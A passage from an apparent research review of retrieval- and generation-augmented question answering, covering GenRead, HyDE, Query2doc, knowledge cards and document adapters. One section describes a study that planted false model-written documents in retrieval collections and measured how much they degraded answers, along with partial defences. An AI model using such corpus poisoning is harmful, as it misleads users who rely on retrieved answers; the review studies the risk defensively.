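In the hand-marked sample, FiD with 100 retrieved passages rose from 47.8% to 64.8%, less than half the gain of InstructGPT without passages. InstructGPT with example questions came first of the 12 systems at 75.8%, just ahead of two retrieval systems at 73.1%, even though its EM had been far below theirs. Kamalloo and colleagues did not test GenRead, and its trained reader had learned to word answers in NQ's style, so it would presumably have gained less than InstructGPT. Even so, the result suggests that a 4.5-point difference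 in EM on NQ is weak evidence about which system answers more questions correctly.

The dates happened to favour DPR in this comparison, but in general a model's weights are harder to update than a document collection. *Atlas* includes a test on questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club a footballer plays for. After training on the 2017 answers, Atlas got 53.1% of the 2020 answers right when given a 2020 edition of Wikipedia, with no retraining. A closed-book T5 model got 2.9%. Zhang and Choi had less success with replacing the collection. Even with an updated Wikipedia, their retrieval systems were about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed than on the others. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GenRead can't be updated by replacing a collection and would probably need some retraining to learn new facts.

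### One hundred answers checked by hand

To find out what went wrong on NQ, Yu and colleagues examined 100 of GenRead's answers. EM counted 49 as correct. They sorted the other 51 by cause:

| Cause | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the date | 13 | The National League's most valuable player, with no year given |
| Accepted answers incomplete | 16 | "Oklahoma" where NQ accepts "Tulsa, Oklahoma" |
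| False statement in the passage | 8 | A character's death in *Stranger Things* |
| Answer missing from the passages | 4 | When people first made coffee into a drink |
| Reader failed to find the answer | 10 | The release date of the fourth *Divergent* film |

These numbers add up to 100, but they differ slightly from the paper's text. The text reports 22 real errors, then divides them into 12 from generation and 12 from reading, which makes 24. The second 12 should probably be 10.

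The *Stranger Things* case shows how a false passage leads to a wrong answer. The question asks who died in the first episode of the series. InstructGPT wrote that a monster called the Demogorgon kills Will Byers. Will is alive at the end of the season, but the claim fits the plot because he goes missing and the other characters look for him. The reader model answered "Will". The accepted answers in NQ are Benny and Barb, and the system with DPR answered "Barb" from a passage about her death early in the season.

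The coffee passage covered the early history of the coffee tree, and GenRead answered "the 10th century" instead of the 15th. For *Divergent*, the passage correctly stated that the studio had planned the film for June 2017 and then delayed it indefinitely, but the reader model answered with the date and left out the delay. The accepted answer is that the film was never made.

Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, InstructGPT named George Mason's Virginia Declaration of Rights as the first declaration of human rights, and the paper treats this as a hallucination. NQ's answer to who wrote the first declaration is "Cyrus Cylinder", an ancient object, not a person. It is considered the first declaration because an Iranian government once described it that way. "Oklahoma" is also a rather generous match for "Tulsa, Oklahoma".

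The authors attributed 29 of the 51 failures to problems with the dataset. GenRead answered 49 of the remaining 71 questions correctly, or 69%. That figure isn't comparable with DPR's EM score, because nobody cleaned up DPR's answers in the same way.

More than 8% of generated passages may contain falsehoods. The study found the eight false passages by looking for causes of wrong answers, so it would miss a false statement in a passage that led to a correct answer. With only 100 answers, the rate of errors from false passages could also plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

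### Only the largest generator beat DPR

Yu and colleagues tested how the generator's size affects accuracy by having four versions of InstructGPT write passages for the same 3-billion-parameter reader. They give the sizes as 150 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on TriviaQA and WebQ rose with each increase in size, but only the largest version's passages gave higher accuracy than the ones DPR retrieved.

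The paper calls this an emergent ability, one that appears only in large models. However, accuracy improved across all four sizes, and only the lead over DPR appeared suddenly. A smaller model would have beaten a weaker retriever. The two largest models also differ greatly in size, so the experiment can't show how large a model must be to outscore DPR.

Other generators gave mixed results. With passages from Meta's OPT, the reader scored 62.1 on TriviaQA, below DPR's 66.3, but 51.8 on WebQ, slightly above DPR's 50.8. With passages from OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on computer code as well as text, it scored 72.6 on TriviaQA and 55.4 on WebQ, both higher than with InstructGPT's passages.

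### Working out the cost

Yu and colleagues also estimated how much computation each method needs, counting roughly one operation per parameter for each token a model processes. DPR's encoder has 110 million parameters and must encode 21 million passages of 100 tokens once:

110 million × 21 million × 100 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

After that, a search encodes a question of about 20 tokens and compares its vector with every stored one. Each comparison takes 768 multiplications and 767 additions:

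110 million × 20 + 21 million × 1,535 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations

(The paper prints 3.2 × 10¹⁰, apparently leaving out the encoding of the question.) Generating ten passages of 55 tokens with InstructGPT takes far more:

175 billion × 10 × 55 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹³ operations

Generation therefore takes less compute than retrieval only for about the first 2,400 questions. That number is the compute needed to build the index, 2.3 × 10¹⁷, divided by the difference in compute per question between the two methods. The paper's figure of 2,473 doesn't follow from its own numbers, but the discrepancy makes no practical difference.

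Writing passages for the 3,610 questions in NQ's test set takes more computation than indexing Wikipedia. By the same calculation, writing them for NQ's training questions takes about 33 times as much computation as the indexing.

Even this estimate probably favours generation too much, because it counts only the tokens that InstructGPT writes. With clustering, InstructGPT must also process the five examples in each prompt. If each example is about as long as its output, processing the prompt takes several times as much computation as writing the passage. The estimate also ignores the computation needed to train either model, and practical matters such as memory and delay.

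### Which comparisons are fair

The supervised comparison with DPR is a fair test of which source supplies the better ten passages, since the reader was the same size and read the same number from each. It is a less fair test of complete systems because the ten-passage limit favors GenRead. DPR can return 100 passages from the same search, whereas GenRead needs substantial computation to generate each extra one. With 100 DPR passages, the 770-million-parameter reader scored 51.4 on NQ and 67.6 on TriviaQA, higher than the 3-billion-parameter reader scored with ten DPR passages. GenRead still beat the 100-passage DPR system by 4.0 points on TriviaQA and 3.9 on WebQ, the margins the paper highlights.

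GenRead's claim to the best results of the time depends on the choice of DPR as the retriever. DPR dated from 2020, and better retrieval systems already existed. FiD-KD, published by Izacard and Grave in 2021, uses the reader to teach the retriever which passages are useful. It scored 54.7 on NQ and 73.3 on TriviaQA, above GenRead on both. Even the merged passages, at 54.0 and 74.3, beat FiD-KD only on TriviaQA. *Atlas*, released a month before GenRead, reports scores of 60.4 and 79.8 for a system with 11 billion parameters that searched web pages as well as Wikipedia. That system was much larger than GenRead's 3-billion-parameter reader, but GenRead also relied on a generator with 175 billion parameters.

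Memorised questions could also have improved GenRead's strongest results. TriviaQA's questions come from public quiz websites, and InstructGPT's training data may have included some of those pages, with the answers. Yu and colleagues report no check for this. A model that recalls a quiz answer can write a passage around it that would look the same as one based on broader knowledge of the subject.

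## Generated passages as search queries and as stored documents (from late 2022)

A false statement in a GenRead passage can end up in the answer. GAR avoids this by using generated text only to search. From December 2022, several groups returned to GAR's design with much larger models, which can write the passage without further training. Other researchers studied collections that include generated documents, which a retriever finds like any others.

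### Searching with a hypothetical document

Training a dense retriever like DPR takes many labelled questions. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, got around this by comparing documents only with other documents. Their method, HyDE (short for hypothetical document embeddings), has four steps:

1. InstructGPT receives the query and an instruction to write a passage that answers it. The instruction depends on the task. For a scientific claim, for example, it asks for a passage from a scientific paper.
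2. Contriever, which needs no labelled questions, turns the passage into a vector.
3. If InstructGPT has written several passages, HyDE averages their vectors. The average can also include the vector of the query itself.
4. The search returns the real documents whose vectors have the highest dot product with this average.

With N generated passages d_1 to d_N, a query q and an encoder f, the search vector is

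v = (1/(N+1)) · [Σ_k f(d_k) + f(q)]

Gao and colleagues expected false details in the passages to do little harm. A passage only has to resemble a relevant document, and a single vector cannot hold all of a passage's details, so the encoder should keep the subject and lose specifics such as a wrong date. They did not test this directly, and it is more plausible for a wrong date than for a wrong name. For the Nobel question, a passage about Hendrik Lorentz could well lead the search to pages about Lorentz.

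The main tests used web searches from two evaluation sets, DL19 and DL20, for which people had graded the relevance of many passages. The measure, nDCG@10, gives credit for relevant passages among the top ten results, and more credit the higher they rank. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Search method | DL19 | DL20 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| Contriever | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| HyDE with Contriever | 61.3 | 57.9 |
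| Contriever fine-tuned on labelled searches | 62.1 | 63.2 |

HyDE also improved on Contriever in all six of the more specialised collections that Gao and colleagues tried, and in Swahili, Korean, Japanese and Bengali. Its results depended heavily on the generator, and with an 11-billion-parameter model in place of InstructGPT, it scored only 48.9 on DL19. When the researchers combined HyDE with the fine-tuned Contriever, passages from this smaller model lowered the score from 62.1 to 60.2, while InstructGPT's raised it to 67.4. They recommended HyDE mainly for new search systems, which have no record of past searches to train a retriever on.

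### Adding the passage to the query

*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) keeps the original query and appends the generated passage to it. The generator's prompt includes four example queries with passages. For BM25, the system repeats the query five times before adding the passage, because the much longer passage would otherwise outweigh the query.

This raised BM25's score from 51.2 to 66.2 on DL19 and from 47.7 to 62.9 on DL20. Searching with the passage alone scored 48.7 and 44.5, lower than the plain query, so the search still had to include the user's original query. Dense retrievers gained less, even though Wang and colleagues trained them on expanded queries. On DL19, DPR gained 4.0 points and E5, a stronger retriever, gained only 0.6. The method is also slow. A plain BM25 search took 16 milliseconds and an expanded one took 177, plus more than two seconds for the language model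 to write the passage.

In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*. It correctly named Randy Newman and the song, "It's a Jungle Out There", but wrote that the series had used it since its premiere in 2002. The song became the theme only in the second season. The wrong date makes little difference to a search that also includes the singer's name and the song's title.

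### When the generated text makes search worse

Later the same year, *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 ways of expanding queries or documents on 24 retrieval models. Expansion generally helped weak models and harmed strong ones. On DL19, HyDE raised one DPR version's score of 38.4 by 18.8 points but lowered MonoT5-3B's score of 71.7 by 4.0 points. MonoT5-3B is a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate passage together.

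Weller and colleagues then examined 30 cases in which expansion had lowered the score. Two were labelling errors. In the other 28, the added text contained irrelevant terms that diluted the query or keywords that made the wrong document look relevant. For instance, a model added the phrase "Home Equity Line of Credit" to a question about using bitcoins as collateral. The added text wasn't false, but it moved an irrelevant document about such loans above the relevant one.

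They found an exception for very long queries, which the language model often shortens into something closer to what retrievers are trained on. The exception does not always hold. On a dataset of long descriptions of half-remembered things, HyDE lowered MonoT5-3B's score by 26.8 points.

### Does the generator need to know the answer?

If only the passage's general subject mattered, HyDE and Query2doc would work about as well when the model doesn't know the answer. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested this with fact-checking, where the retriever has to find evidence for or against a claim. Another model checked whether any sentence in the generated document followed from the evidence annotators had marked as correct. Across seven generators and three datasets, at least one sentence did for 28% to 84% of claims.

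On FEVER, Contriever retrieved 26.8% of the marked evidence in its top five results without expansion. With HyDE and GPT-4o-mini, it retrieved 40.0% for claims whose generated document contained a sentence entailed by the marked evidence, and 23.4% for the rest. The results for Query2doc were similar. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on the benchmarks' source material, which would make the methods look better than they are on new or obscure facts.

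That concern is reasonable, but the comparison has a weakness. The 26.8% figure covers all claims, and those for which the model wrote no supported sentence may be harder to search for anyway. These methods are supposed to recall facts from Wikipedia, so doing so is not cheating on a benchmark, although they should help less where the model has nothing to recall.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They had Llama 3 8B answer each question, then measured the gain from expansion separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong. The figures below are changes in nDCG@10 from expanding queries with Query2doc.

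| Dataset and retriever | Model answered wrongly | Model answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web searches), BM25 | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| NQ, BM25 | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| NQ, Contriever | −2.3 | +2.5 |

Knowing the answer helped in all three cases, but on NQ, BM25 improved a lot even when the model answered wrongly. A wrong passage can still supply useful words about the subject, as Gao and colleagues had hoped. But Abe and colleagues sorted the NQ questions by exact match, so the "wrong" group probably includes some correct answers, which would make the gain look larger than it is. They also found that expansion helped find documents about the most popular meaning of an ambiguous query, but not about the less popular ones.

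### Results with newer retrievers

By 2026, the main question was whether expansion still helped retrievers that were already good. Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, ran ten methods under the same conditions, with GPT-4.1 as the main generator. HyDE was not among them, but Query2doc was. These are its nDCG@10 scores without examples in the prompt:

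| Retriever | DL19, plain query | DL19, Query2doc | DL20, plain query | DL20, Query2doc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.6 | 68.7 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| SPLADE | 73.1 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| BGE | 70.2 | 72.8 | 67.7 | 73.9 |

SPLADE, a neural retriever, already adds related words to each query, which may be why adding more worsens its results. BGE, a dense retriever, improved on these web searches, but its score on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, fell from 63.6 to 61.9. BM25 with Query2doc came close to BGE with plain queries, and Bigdeli and colleagues suggest it as a cheaper alternative because it needs no vector index. However, it requires a language model call for every search.

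Sun (2026), in *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, traced much of the harm to how systems combine the passage with the query. With a larger version of BGE, searching by HyDE's passage alone lowered the average score over 14 datasets from 53.9 to 48.9. Encoding the query and the same passage separately, then giving the passage a weight of only 15%, raised it to 54.9:

v = normalise(0.85 · f(q) + 0.15 · f(d))

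At this weight, no passage, however wrong, can turn the search vector more than about 10 degrees from the query vector. The comparison is slightly unfair to HyDE, since Gao and colleagues also described a version that includes the query in the average. Even so, the improvement over the plain query is only one point, which is small given that every search requires running a language model.

Specialised systems show a similar pattern. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which describes an AI system for astrophysics research, reports a recall of 48.7% in the top ten results with HyDE and 49.7% without. HyDE ranked the target paper significantly lower when a question had only one, but it brought more relevant papers into the wider pool of candidates when a question had several. The developers therefore plan to use the generated text to collect candidates and the original query to rank them.

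### Storing generated documents in the collection

HyDE discards its generated passage after the search, but a generated passage stored in the collection can reach the reader, along with any errors, whenever a later query matches it. However, a document generated for a common question may be easier to find than the scattered originals.

Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, tested adding one generated document per query to the collection. The model wrote some documents from memory and produced others by rewriting or summarizing existing passages. Crowdworkers judged 95% to 100% of the documents written from memory to be relevant. But the collection supported only 70% to 92% of the sentences in those documents, compared with 97% to 100% for rewrites of a single passage.

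For question answering, Zur and colleagues used NQ and left out the documents written from memory. Llama 3 answered 41.9% of the questions correctly without retrieval, 38.3% with five Wikipedia passages from BM25, and between 46.9% and 49.3% with generated documents in the collection. The results with generated documents are a best case, because they chose source passages they knew contained the accepted answer and had the model rewrite them for that question. The experiment shows that rewriting can make existing facts easier to find, but it does not test whether knowledge from a model's parameters is worth storing.

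### Do retrievers favour model-written text?

Generated documents may also have an unearned advantage in search. In 2023, Dai and colleagues found that neural retrievers tend to rank model-written passages above human-written ones with similar meaning, an effect they called source bias. (Readers can favour generated passages too, but that is a separate effect.)

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes source bias to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text. Retrievers built on language models would then overrate such text regardless of its relevance. But in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), perplexity did not predict which passages retrievers preferred, and the bias depended on their training. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO consistently made retrievers prefer model-written text, while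 fine-tuning on a version of NQ shifted them towards human text.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers an explanation that fits these results. In some training data, relevant passages differ from irrelevant ones in superficial stylistic features, and a retriever learns to use those features as a shortcut. It then ranks model-written text higher if that text shares the features of the relevant passages. If this explanation is right, better training data could reduce the bias.

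### Planting false documents

Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, measured what happens to answers when false model-written documents enter the collection. They used 1,500 NQ questions with Wikipedia, and 1,534 questions about COVID-19 with news articles from 2020. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote one document in each of four ways:

- It wrote a background document with a prompt like GenRead's, so any falsehoods were accidental.
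- It wrote a document supporting a false answer that the researchers supplied.
- It edited a real passage as little as possible to support the false answer.
- It restated the false answer in ten different ways.

The researchers added each set separately. The new text made up about 0.1% of the news collection and at most 0.02% of Wikipedia. The table gives EM for two of the four systems they tested, DPR with a FiD reader and BM25 with a GPT-3.5 reader.

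| Documents added | NQ, DPR and FiD | NQ, BM25 and GPT-3.5 | News, DPR and FiD | News, BM25 and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 28.2 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| GenRead-style | 47.4 | 28.3 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| Written for a false answer | 42.3 | 22.6 | 15.7 | 13.4 |
| Edited real passage | 42.8 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 24.7 |
| False answer restated | 30.5 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 8.6 |

Restating the false answer reduced EM the most, by up to 87%, although people would find such text the easiest to recognise as fake. The text repeats the question's words in every sentence, which makes BM25 especially likely to retrieve it.

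The GenRead-style documents are the most relevant to ordinary use because they weren't meant to deceive. They had little effect on NQ but reduced the BM25 system's EM on the news questions by 39%. Pan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 learned the contents of Wikipedia better than the news. If so, storing generated text is most dangerous on the subjects a model has learned least well. However, the experiment's conditions are harsher than those in most real collections would be, because every test question had a document written for it.

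None of the defences fully solved the problem. A classifier trained on the same kind of fake documents detected them well, but one trained on other model-written text did little better than guessing. Warning GPT-3.5 that some passages might be misleading had mixed results, and giving readers more passages barely helped. Splitting the passages into groups, answering from each group and taking a vote worked best. With DPR and GPT-3.5 on NQ, voting raised EM from 23.7 to 29.0 when the collection contained the restated falsehoods. The same system scored 37.1 with a clean collection and no vote.

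## Knowledge cards: small specialist models that write the passage (2023)

GenRead and recitation can only draw on facts the large model has already stored. Such a model misses events after its training data ends, is unreliable on rare facts and costs a great deal to retrain. In *Knowledge Card*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed leaving the large model unchanged and having small specialist models, which they called knowledge cards, write the passages. To add knowledge of an election, for example, someone trains a new card on news about it and adds the passages it generates to the large model's prompt.

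The design suits models available only through an online interface, because users cannot change their weights but can choose what goes into their prompts. It also lets different groups train cards on their own subjects and share them. Feng and colleagues argue that cards are easier to share and use than document collections. This is debatable, since a 1.3-billion-parameter model takes up about 2.6 gigabytes, far more than the text of several thousand news articles.

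### Twenty-five cards and three filters

Feng and colleagues took the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT and trained 25 copies further, each on a different source. The sources included Wikipedia, biomedical papers, legal contracts, film reviews, Reddit posts and mathematics problems. Some were knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), which the researchers first turned into sentences. Training one card took between seven hours and ten days on a cluster of 16 GPUs.

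A card receives the question and simply continues the text, with no instruction to write an encyclopedia article. Small models often do this badly. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their cards sometimes drift off the subject or produce garbled text, and most cards have nothing useful to add to a given question. Three filters therefore process the passages before the large model reads them:

1. **Relevance.** An encoder compares each passage with the question, as in dense retrieval, and the filter keeps the most similar passages.
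2. **Length.** A summarisation model shortens each remaining passage, so that several fit in the prompt.
3. **Factuality.** Two other models score each passage, and the filter samples from those with the highest scores.

The factuality score s of a passage d is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1:

s(d) = ½ · [sum-fact(d̃ | d) + max_i fact-check(d | t_i)]

Here d̃ is a summary of the passage, and the term sum-fact measures whether it is faithful to the original. To compute the other term, the system searches Wikipedia for documents t_1, t_2 and so on, uses a fact-checking model to score how well each one supports the passage, and keeps only the highest score.

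Always keeping the highest-scoring passages would work against recent facts, which Wikipedia may not yet cover. The filter therefore keeps the k best passages as candidates and draws from them at random, with probabilities

p(d̃_i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where the sum covers the k candidates. All other passages have a probability of zero.

This rule is lenient. In the standard settings, the factuality filter receives five passages and keeps three. Since k must be larger than three, k is four or five, so the filter excludes at most one passage before drawing from the rest. Among these candidates, a passage with a score of 0.9 is only about 1.5 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.5.

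### Bottom-up and top-down

Feng and colleagues tested two ways of connecting the cards to a large model, which in most experiments was Codex. In the bottom-up procedure, every card contributes to every question:

1. Each card writes three passages, which makes 75 with 25 cards.
2. The relevance filter keeps five, the length filter shortens them, and the factuality filter picks three.
3. Codex receives the three passages, followed by the question, and answers.

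Writing more passages per card made little difference, because a card's passages were mostly alike. GenRead had the same problem with repeated sampling.

In the top-down procedure, Codex decides whether it needs help. The prompt contains the question and "Do you need more information? (Yes or No)", along with examples of questions that Codex can and cannot answer unaided. If Codex answers no, it goes straight to the answer. If it answers yes, the system selects one card in either of two ways:

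- With automatic selection, Codex states what kind of information it needs, and the encoder finds the card whose description is closest to that reply.
- With explicit selection, Codex picks a card from a list of descriptions, such as "biomedical literature".

The chosen card writes several passages, and the one with the highest factuality score goes into the prompt. The procedure can then repeat, although the standard settings limit it to one round. In the paper's example, Codex must name the senior senator from Tom Brady's birthplace, and it replies that it needs Brady's home state. A card supplies a passage about his hometown of San Mateo, California, and Codex can then answer from its own knowledge of California's senators.

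When asked whether it needed help, Codex often answered correctly, but in a noticeable share of cases it output "no" and then answered the task question wrongly. The reply also depended on wording. When Feng and colleagues phrased the yes-or-no question in three ways, Codex gave the same reply to all three in 79.9% of cases.

### Results with Codex

The researchers used three tests. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 school and university subjects. In misinformation detection, the model decides whether a news article is trustworthy, and is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. In MidtermQA, which Feng and colleagues created, the model identifies the winners of 510 races in the US midterm elections of November 2022, which took place after Codex's training data ends. In the "open-book" version, the model must name the winner without a list of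 options, and despite the name, the test itself supplies no documents. In the two-way version, the model chooses between the two leading candidates.

| System | MMLU | Misinformation, two-way | MidtermQA, naming the winner (EM) | MidtermQA, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 68.3 | 65.6 | 55.1 | 90.9 |
| REPLUG LSR (retrieval) | 71.8 | 78.8 | 37.2 | 86.9 |
| Codex with retrieved election news | – | – | 52.1 | 84.7 |
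| Recitation | 71.9 | 65.0 | 44.4 | 89.3 |
| GenRead | – | 66.1 | 55.6 | 77.4 |
| Cards, bottom-up | 70.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| Cards, top-down, automatic | 72.0 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Cards, top-down, explicit | 72.8 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 91.9 |

On MMLU, the best card system improved on Codex by 4.5 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 6.6%. Codex gained 3.6 points just by reciting its own knowledge, so the 25 cards added less than a point beyond that. The bottom-up procedure did worse than recitation. Feng and colleagues suggest that passages interfere with answering mathematics questions, which need no outside facts.

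The gains in misinformation detection were much larger. Recitation and GenRead left Codex's score almost unchanged, while all three card systems raised it by more than 20 points. The paper attributes bottom-up's strong results to its combination of knowledge from several domains. This explanation may not hold for the two-way test, where bottom-up scored 90.0 with the Wikipedia card alone, slightly more than with all the cards. The other cards did help in a harder version that separates trusted news, hoaxes, propaganda and satire, where bottom-up scored 70.6 with the full set and 65.3 with the Wikipedia card alone.

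Adding a card can also lower accuracy. In a test with GPT-3.5 as the large model, balanced accuracy rose from 80.1 with no cards to 85.7 with four cards covering biomedicine, films, books and news. A fifth card, trained on Wikipedia, lowered it to 76.5, below the score with no cards. The same card raised macro F1 from 73.1 to 75.3, so whether it helped depends on the measure.

### What the election test measures

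The clearest evidence that a card can update a large model comes from the 88 races that the incumbent did not win. Codex alone named the winner in one of them, while the card systems named the winner in 63 with bottom-up, 77 with automatic selection and 42 with explicit selection. For Nevada's governor, Codex named the sitting governor, Steve Sisolak, and the card system correctly named Joe Lombardo. For Indiana's second congressional district, however, the card system replaced one wrong name with another.

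Automatic and explicit selection start with the same yes-or-no question, so the large difference between them probably comes from Codex picking an unsuitable card from the list.

The two-way version measures new knowledge poorly. If incumbents won the other 422 races, always choosing the incumbent would be right 83% of the time, and Codex scored 90.9 without any news of the election. Bottom-up lowered this to 81.6, which is also less than bottom-up scored when naming the winner outright, though that should be harder. Feng and colleagues don't explain this result.

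They write that Codex did worse on MidtermQA with all the methods that draw on its own knowledge. Their table supports this for both multiple-choice versions of the test. But when Codex had to name the winner, GenRead made no real difference, scoring 55.6 against 55.1 for Codex alone. Recitation lowered the score to 44.4.

### Cards against retrieval

Feng and colleagues compared the card trained on election news with a search of the same news, using an earlier system by Si and colleagues in which Codex reads passages found by Contriever. That system scored 52.1, lower than Codex without any passages and far below the cards. Since its collection covers the election, the low score suggests that the search often missed the right article. Contriever compares general meaning, while questions about "the 24th congressional district of Texas" depend on exact names and numbers. BM25 would have been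 an obvious alternative, but the paper reports no test of it on the election news. The result therefore shows that the card beat one retriever, which is weak evidence that cards store news better than a searchable collection does.

The card system also uses retrieval, because its factuality filter searches Wikipedia. Codex never sees the Wikipedia text, but the search influences which passages it reads. On MidtermQA, the filter could favour passages that named the right winner if the search returned pages updated after the election. Feng and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that true statements about recent events would get low scores.

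The researchers tested how much each filter matters by removing them one at a time from the bottom-up procedure. Every removal lowered the scores, and removing the factuality filter lowered them most. This supports using the filter, but it also means that part of the system's success depends on retrieval. The experiment covered only misinformation detection, so the filter's contribution to the election results is unknown.

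With only the Wikipedia card, bottom-up scored 90.0, compared with 78.8 for REPLUG, which searched Wikipedia. The filters probably contributed little to that result, because in the standard settings one card writes three passages and Codex reads three, which would leave nothing to discard. The top-down procedures scored only about 80.7, so the advantage over retrieval depended heavily on how the system used the card.

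Feng and colleagues note that sharing cards also creates a security risk, because someone could train a card on propaganda and offer it as an ordinary source of knowledge. A person can read through a suspicious document collection but can judge a card only by the text it generates.

### From written passages to adapters

Later research kept the idea of replaceable modules but mostly dropped the written passage. Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, stored each document as an adapter, a small set of numbers that temporarily changes the large model's own weights. They used a common technique called LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

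W′ = W + A·Bᵀ

Only A and B change during training. To make an adapter, the model first rewrites the document once and generates three questions with answers. The system then trains A and B on the document, questions and answers. It adds this material because earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can memorise a text and still fail to answer questions about it.

At question time, BM25 finds three documents. The system adds up their adapters, applies the sum to the model, and gives the model only the question. This method still needs a search, but the prompt stays short however many documents the search returns.

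Storage is a serious drawback. Each adapter takes up 4.72 megabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, so adapters for the 21 million passages in DPR's copy of Wikipedia would need about 99 terabytes. Su and colleagues suggest making adapters only for the most popular documents. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for, whereas a card's passage can be used with any language model.

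With Llama 3 8B, adapters scored higher than retrieved text in the prompt on all four datasets. On HotpotQA, for example, the F1 score was 22.8 with retrieved text, 35.6 with adapters, and 45.6 with both. F1 measures how many of the accepted words an answer contains, with a penalty for extra words.

Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that F1 had favoured the adapters because they make answers shorter. One of their questions was what the singer Tamar Braxton fractured in an accident. The model with the text in its prompt answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" and scored an F1 of 0.33. With the adapter, it answered "her nose" and scored 1.0. When Tang and colleagues counted any answer with the right content as correct, two of the three models scored lower on average with adapters alone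 than with retrieved text. All three had their best average with both.

They also wrote 600 questions about news articles from 2025, which none of the models had seen in training. Each system received the right passages, as text, as adapters or as both:

| Model | Neither | Adapters | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
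| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

The adapters had stored very little of the news, but this does not seem to be a limit of adapters in general. *Where Should a Document Live* (September 2026) reports better results from different experiments. The average score was 64.5 when the right document was stored in an adapter, 73.6 when it was in the prompt and 24.9 when it was in neither. Tang and colleagues' adapters were very small and briefly trained, which probably explains much of the difference.

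*Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (Caccia, Ansell and colleagues, 2025) trained each adapter to make a model without the document behave like the same model with the document in its prompt. This worked better than training the adapter to predict the document's words.

Other systems avoid training an adapter for every document. Doc-to-LoRA, examined in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026), uses a separate network to convert a document into an adapter in one pass. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports an F1 on SQuAD of 29.6 for Doc-to-LoRA and 71.1 for putting the document in the prompt. F1 probably makes the adapters look worse than they are. Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained 79.1% of the accepted words, not far below the 89.6% with the document in the prompt, but they also contained many extra words, which lowers F1.

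### Do adapters store facts or a way of reading?

Tang and colleagues got their best results by giving the model a document twice, as an adapter and as text. It is hard to tell whether the adapter holds facts from the document or just makes the model better at picking short answers out of any text.

In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues separated these possibilities in October 2026. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles and gave the model two tests. In the open-book test, the article is in the prompt. In the cloze test, the model fills a gap in a sentence about the article without seeing the article, so the missing fact must come from its weights.

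An article's own adapter raised the open-book score from 50.4 to 82.2, and raised cloze recall by 9.4 points. Pulici and colleagues then replaced it with other adapters and calculated how much of the improvement remained:

share = (score with the other adapter − score with none) / (score with the article's own adapter − score with none)

For groups of 16 to 32 articles, the shares were:

| Adapter in use | Open-book | Cloze |
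|---|---|---|
| Trained on an article outside the group | 82% | 2% |
| All the group's adapters merged into one | 87–89% | 12–16% |
| One adapter trained on the whole group | 99% | 94% |

An adapter for the wrong article therefore helped nearly as much as the right one when the model could read the text, but didn't help without the text. Most of the open-book gain came from a way of reading that all the adapters learned. In a related experiment, adapters trained on an article's questions without its text scored 77.3 on the open-book test, but recalled less on the cloze test than the model with no adapter.

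The cloze figures are uncertain because there was little improvement to divide. The model had probably seen these Wikipedia articles in its original training and could already fill many of the gaps. For the merged adapters, the margin of error includes zero. Merging 16 or more adapters is also a harsher test than merging three, as Su and colleagues did.

Tang and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation with a general adapter trained on 400 mixed examples, but their results were uneven. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, text plus the general adapter scored 73.0, while text plus the documents' own adapters scored 80.3, so the document adapters seemed to add something. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultihopQA, the general adapter scored higher, 47.3 to 40.0.

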